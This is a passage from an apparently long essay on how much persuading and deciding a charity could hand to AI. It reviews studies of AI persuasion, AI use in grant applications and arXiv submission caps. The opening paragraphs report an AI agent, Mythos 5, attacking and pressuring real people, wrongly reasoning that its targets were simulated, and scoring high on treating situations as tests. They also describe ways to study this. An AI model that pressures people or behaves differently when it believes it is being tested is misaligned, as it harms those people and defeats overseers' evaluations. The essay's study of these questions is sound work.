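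Playing a part could mean acting out the personality in the soul document. Researchers can test this by giving the agent the same refusal many times, with and without the line about not standing down. It could also mean treating real people as characters in an exercise, but the agent's own reasoning is poor evidence of whether it is doing this. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the AISI incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

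Newer models behaved better in reruns, but Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Readings of a model's internal activity may help answer this. In Anthropic's audits, an investigator examines these readings and a judge scores, from 1 to 10, how far the model treats the situation as a test and acts on that. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the score leaves out how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, which anyone trying to explain an attack would want to know.

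If an agent learned during training to pressure people, comparing its earlier and later versions should show the change. If a version from before reinforcement learning rarely pressures reviewers and a later one often does, the rewards are probably the cause, particularly if some of them depended on a person's approval. Researchers could also vary whether pressure can work. An agent that uses pressure as part of a plan should press a maintainer who might give way, but not one whose project has closed permanently. An agent that does so out of habit may press both, so this test can't replace the comparison between versions.

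Any of these tests needs many runs. If an agent attacks nobody in 20 attempts, its true rate of attacks could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. To rerun the matplotlib case, researchers would have to know which of the operator's models was running when Shambaugh closed the request.

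## Will people keep the persuading for themselves?

The division of labour also depends on people doing the persuading themselves. A charity could prevent its AI from contacting the ministry, by giving it no email account or web browser, and still ask it to write the letter that a member of staff signs. The AI would then be doing the persuading at the request of the people who were supposed to do it. The temptation is strong because AI is now better at written persuasion than almost anyone the charity could hire.

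### AI against debaters and fundraisers

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person who argued for it, and rated their agreement again. A comparison group chatted about something unrelated to politics. The figures below are in points on this scale.

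| Human persuaders | How far they moved opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The people were well placed to persuade. The debaters included four world champions, helped choose the topics and were paid for about eight hours of research. The canvassers worked for a fundraising firm, earned £140 an hour and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

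In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for years. Talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and talking to the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

Much of the AI's advantage came from speed. It replied in under a second with about 294 words, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. The result may therefore not carry over to a meeting at the ministry, where nobody can say that much that quickly. The people in these conversations were also strangers, and an official may well give more weight to staff who have kept their promises for years.

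The effects on opinion also faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the first. A short-lived effect may be enough to get a permit, because an official only has to agree once. But a household has to agree to use a filter every day, and the families in Bangladesh gave up theirs despite months of encouragement. AI is therefore most tempting for grants and permits, and less obviously useful for keeping filters in use.

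### Eight weeks of hints

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested less overt persuasion. They built a chatbot and paid 3,160 American voters to use it for ordinary tasks. After four weeks, one group's chatbot began arguing against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it could do so naturally in conversation. Another group used an unmodified chatbot for the same eight weeks, then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

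The open conversation shifted support for a monthly payment by 21 percentage points. Eight weeks of hints shifted it by 1 point, which could easily be chance, although a finer scale showed a small effect. Four in ten users in the hints group never saw an argument about basic income, even after the researchers added features that encouraged talk about the economy. Those who saw one hardly changed their views. Users in that group were also slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased, and less willing to recommend it.

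A charity that wants a permit has no reason to hide what it is asking for, so the open conversation is the better guide to how tempting it would be to leave the persuading to an AI. A smaller test in the same study makes the weak effect of hints less reassuring about an AI that wants to influence the charity's own staff. Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which they instructed either to present social media favourably or to give a balanced view. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the eight weeks of hints, and part of the effect remained three weeks later.

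That is closer to how staff would use a technical AI. If they ask which filter to build, they have already raised the subject, so the AI doesn't have to wait for a chance to bring it up.

### Applications for money

Many people already let AI persuade for them. Advertisers on Facebook approve pitches that Meta's model writes, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports of political campaigns using AI to hold text conversations with voters. There is evidence on whether using AI to persuade works for scientists seeking grants.

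Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models*, obtained confidential grant applications, including unsuccessful ones, from two large American universities to the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the National Science Foundation (NSF). They compared the words in each abstract with those in abstracts from 2021, before AI writing tools were common, and in AI rewrites of those 2021 abstracts, to estimate how much of the text an AI had written or edited. AI use rose sharply from 2023. Applicants fell into two groups, one that hardly used AI and another with signs of it in roughly 10% to 15% of the text.

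At NIH, moving from low to high AI use was associated with a rise of about 4 percentage points in the chance of funding. At NSF there was no detectable difference. The comparison is between applications by the same scientist, so it doesn't simply reflect better scientists using more AI. But scientists might use AI most on the applications they care about most, which could explain some or all of the 4 points. *LLM Signals in Funded Grants* (Naser, 2026) uses a much larger set of 221,425 abstracts, but they all come from funded projects, so they can't show whether AI helped anyone win funding.

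Qian and colleagues also found, more importantly for the filter, that applications with more AI use proposed work closer to what the agency had funded the year before. To check whether AI just makes everything sound alike, they had a model rewrite old abstracts, and the rewrites scored almost the same on this measure as the originals. So the ideas themselves seem to have moved towards what funders had already accepted, much as design B resembles the filters that buyers already know. The data can't show whether the AI suggested safer ideas or people with safer ideas used more AI.

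Funders have responded with rules about authorship and volume. Under a July 2025 notice, NIH does not treat applications "substantially developed by AI" as the applicants' original ideas, as Norton (2025) explains in *Supporting Fairness and Originality in NIH Research Applications*. NIH also limits each lead investigator to six applications a year, a rule that took effect that September, according to Ohio State University's *NIH policy update*. The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) makes its investigators certify that the ideas are their own. UCSF's *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications* warns that improper use, such as fabricated citations, can lead to a misconduct review or the loss of an award. NSF has been milder, holding investigators responsible for accuracy and originality and encouraging them to disclose their use of AI.

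### More papers than anyone can check

Limits on volume are spreading because AI produces technical work faster than people can read it. arXiv, a website where researchers share papers before peer review, received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026). Volunteers check the submissions, and if their total time had stayed the same, each paper would now get about half as much of it as two years earlier.

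Since October 2026, arXiv has limited each person to submitting two papers a month. Gault (2026) quotes Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, as saying that a fairly small share of authors were sending in many poor papers, which could delay good ones by days or weeks. The cap has not reduced the total so far. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 submissions in October. At two papers each, those came from at least 21,076 submitters, so limiting the most prolific can't do much about growth among everyone else. The blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get round the cap by taking turns, since it applies only to the person who submits.

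Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap makes the amount of science entering the record depend on human bandwidth rather than on how much science people are doing. That seems accurate, but whether it is a fair criticism depends on whether arXiv could check the papers another way, and Boboris does call the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools.

The same shortage would make enrolment worth more to a water charity. Suppose a ministry has time to consider 20 filter proposals a year. If it receives 25, an average proposal has an 80% chance of a hearing, and a pitch that guarantees one multiplies that chance by only 1.25. If AI makes filters so much easier to design that the ministry receives 400 proposals, the average chance falls to 5%, and the same pitch multiplies it by 20. Better engineering might also get a proposal noticed, but only if somebody reads far enough to see it.

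This doesn't mean the pitch should come from an AI. If all 400 applicants use the same model, all the letters improve, but the ministry still considers only 20. Officials would then have to rely on something harder to mass-produce, such as a visit to a village or the word of someone they trust. arXiv has moved in that direction. Gault reports that in January 2026 it began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established author. Previously, an academic email address was enough. So if AI makes persuasion easy to produce, personal enrolment could become more valuable, at least where gatekeepers are free to change their rules.

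### Who presents the result, and who gets the credit

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that AI agents in its biology laboratory had found an unusual DNA pattern in viruses. The company compared it to CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists now use to edit genes. In *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Hunt (2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research in Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that his team had shared with Claude. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) covers his claim to have described the pattern first.

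Rodríguez Mestre did not allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic said it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists could not read them, according to a New York Times report carried by The Irish Times as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

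Both accounts could be true, because two groups often find the same thing independently. Claude's account of where the idea came from wouldn't settle which is right. The useful evidence is in the training data, the access logs and the instructions that people gave the agents. Somebody at Anthropic has to check that evidence and take responsibility for what they conclude.

Anthropic also sells Claude, so a discovery credited to Claude is good advertising, and the company has a reason to play down its own biologists' part. A university scientist might instead be tempted to play down the AI's part. When people handle the presentation, critics know whom to ask about it, but it can still be biased.

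Credit can determine whether people become allies, as it did with the other scientists in Callon's scallop study. If the water charity announces that its AI invented a filter that a local engineer had described months earlier, the charity may lose the engineer's support even if it did nothing wrong. It would do better to search for earlier work before the announcement, and then to say who set the problem, what the AI contributed and who tested the result.

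### Deciding and relaying

Two members of staff could send the ministry similar letters, both drafted by the AI. One compared the designs, chose A, told the AI what to say and cut a claim that the test data didn't support. The other received a report recommending B, changed the greeting and sent it on. The first made the decision and used some of the AI's wording, while the second passed on the AI's case, even though a person with legal authority signed each letter.

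Avasthi's post against the arXiv cap is an example of borrowing. According to a note at the top, Avasthi "ranted to Claude", had it organise the complaints into a post, and then argued with it and revised the draft. Avasthi already held the opinions before involving the AI. Velez and colleagues disclose that they used AI in the design, implementation, analysis, drafting and editing of their study. They take responsibility for any errors, but readers can't tell from such a broad disclosure which choices the AI influenced.

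The charity could tell the difference by asking the person questions that the letter doesn't answer, such as which design they rejected and what result would make them withdraw this one. Someone who made the decisions could reply straight away, without going back to the AI as a relay would have to. Latour's laboratory head would pass, having understood the science well enough to argue with a sceptic in Aberdeen.

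NIH's rule is about ideas, but the traces of AI that researchers can measure are mostly in the wording. A scientist who has an original idea and lets AI polish every sentence will leave more traces than one who takes the whole idea from an AI and rewrites it by hand. A short interview would probably be a better test than software, but an agency with thousands of applicants can't interview them all.

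The coaching experiment suggests why people might go from learning from an AI to passing on its replies. Hackenburg and colleagues let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards the debaters wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable claims, but the gain in persuasion was only 1 point, too small to distinguish from chance. Debaters who learned from the AI but wrote their own messages got little of its advantage, and would have had to paste in its replies to get the rest.

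If an AI is rewarded for outcomes, a ban on its making pitches fails when employees pass its pitches on, because a successful pitch earns the AI the same reward under an employee's name as under its own. Plain report formats would help a little by giving staff less to copy, and independent approvers could still catch a bad design, but neither would stop a busy employee from asking the AI for a better letter.

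### Is open persuasion by AI a problem?

Many people would see nothing wrong with the charity's letter if every sentence in it were true and the charity told everyone that an AI wrote it. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that cheap persuasion could help small charities compete with richer rivals, and that a conversation full of information may leave people better informed. Human advocacy is often selective or misleading, so an honest AI could be an improvement. If it explains to a family why an unfamiliar filter is safer, the family learns something useful and can still refuse the filter.

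Knowing that an AI wrote a message doesn't seem to make people resist it, either. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes experiments in which people were more open to an opposing view when they believed that an AI had written the message. That is good news for anyone who wants people to listen to each other, but it also means that labeling AI-written messages is not much of a safeguard.

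The main worry is accuracy. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted how persuasive it was, while the number of accurate claims predicted this less well. Whether participants thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was false. Some of the AI models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were much less accurate, but participants couldn't tell which kind they were talking to. A researcher quoted in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) warns that accurate claims can also mislead by omission. A truthful letter about design B does this if it never mentions design A.

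If most charities and ministries rely on a few companies' models, those companies can also influence many decisions at once by choosing what their models will argue for. Hackenburg and colleagues note that this could happen even if everybody had equal access to the models.

For a single water filter, open and accurate persuasion by AI looks mostly harmless, and it may do considerable good if someone checks the claims against the test data. But the division of labour was supposed to limit what the AI steers, and honest persuasion still extends the AI's influence. An AI that designs the filter and then honestly persuades the funder, the ministry and the households has influenced every step of the project. If it has misjudged the filter, it will sincerely argue for it anyway, and the staff who might have noticed the mistake will have had less reason to study the design.

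Keeping this work with people takes longer and probably works less well. Conversations in Hackenburg and colleagues' first experiment typically lasted 14 minutes. At that length, talking to 1,000 households takes about 233 hours, or six weeks for one full-time employee, while an AI could hold all the conversations in an afternoon. The canvassers also moved opinion only a little over half as far as the AI did. Six weeks is a modest delay in a two-year project, but a charity with one fundraiser and dozens of districts would need years, and families who might have agreed on the first day would keep drinking water containing arsenic during that time.
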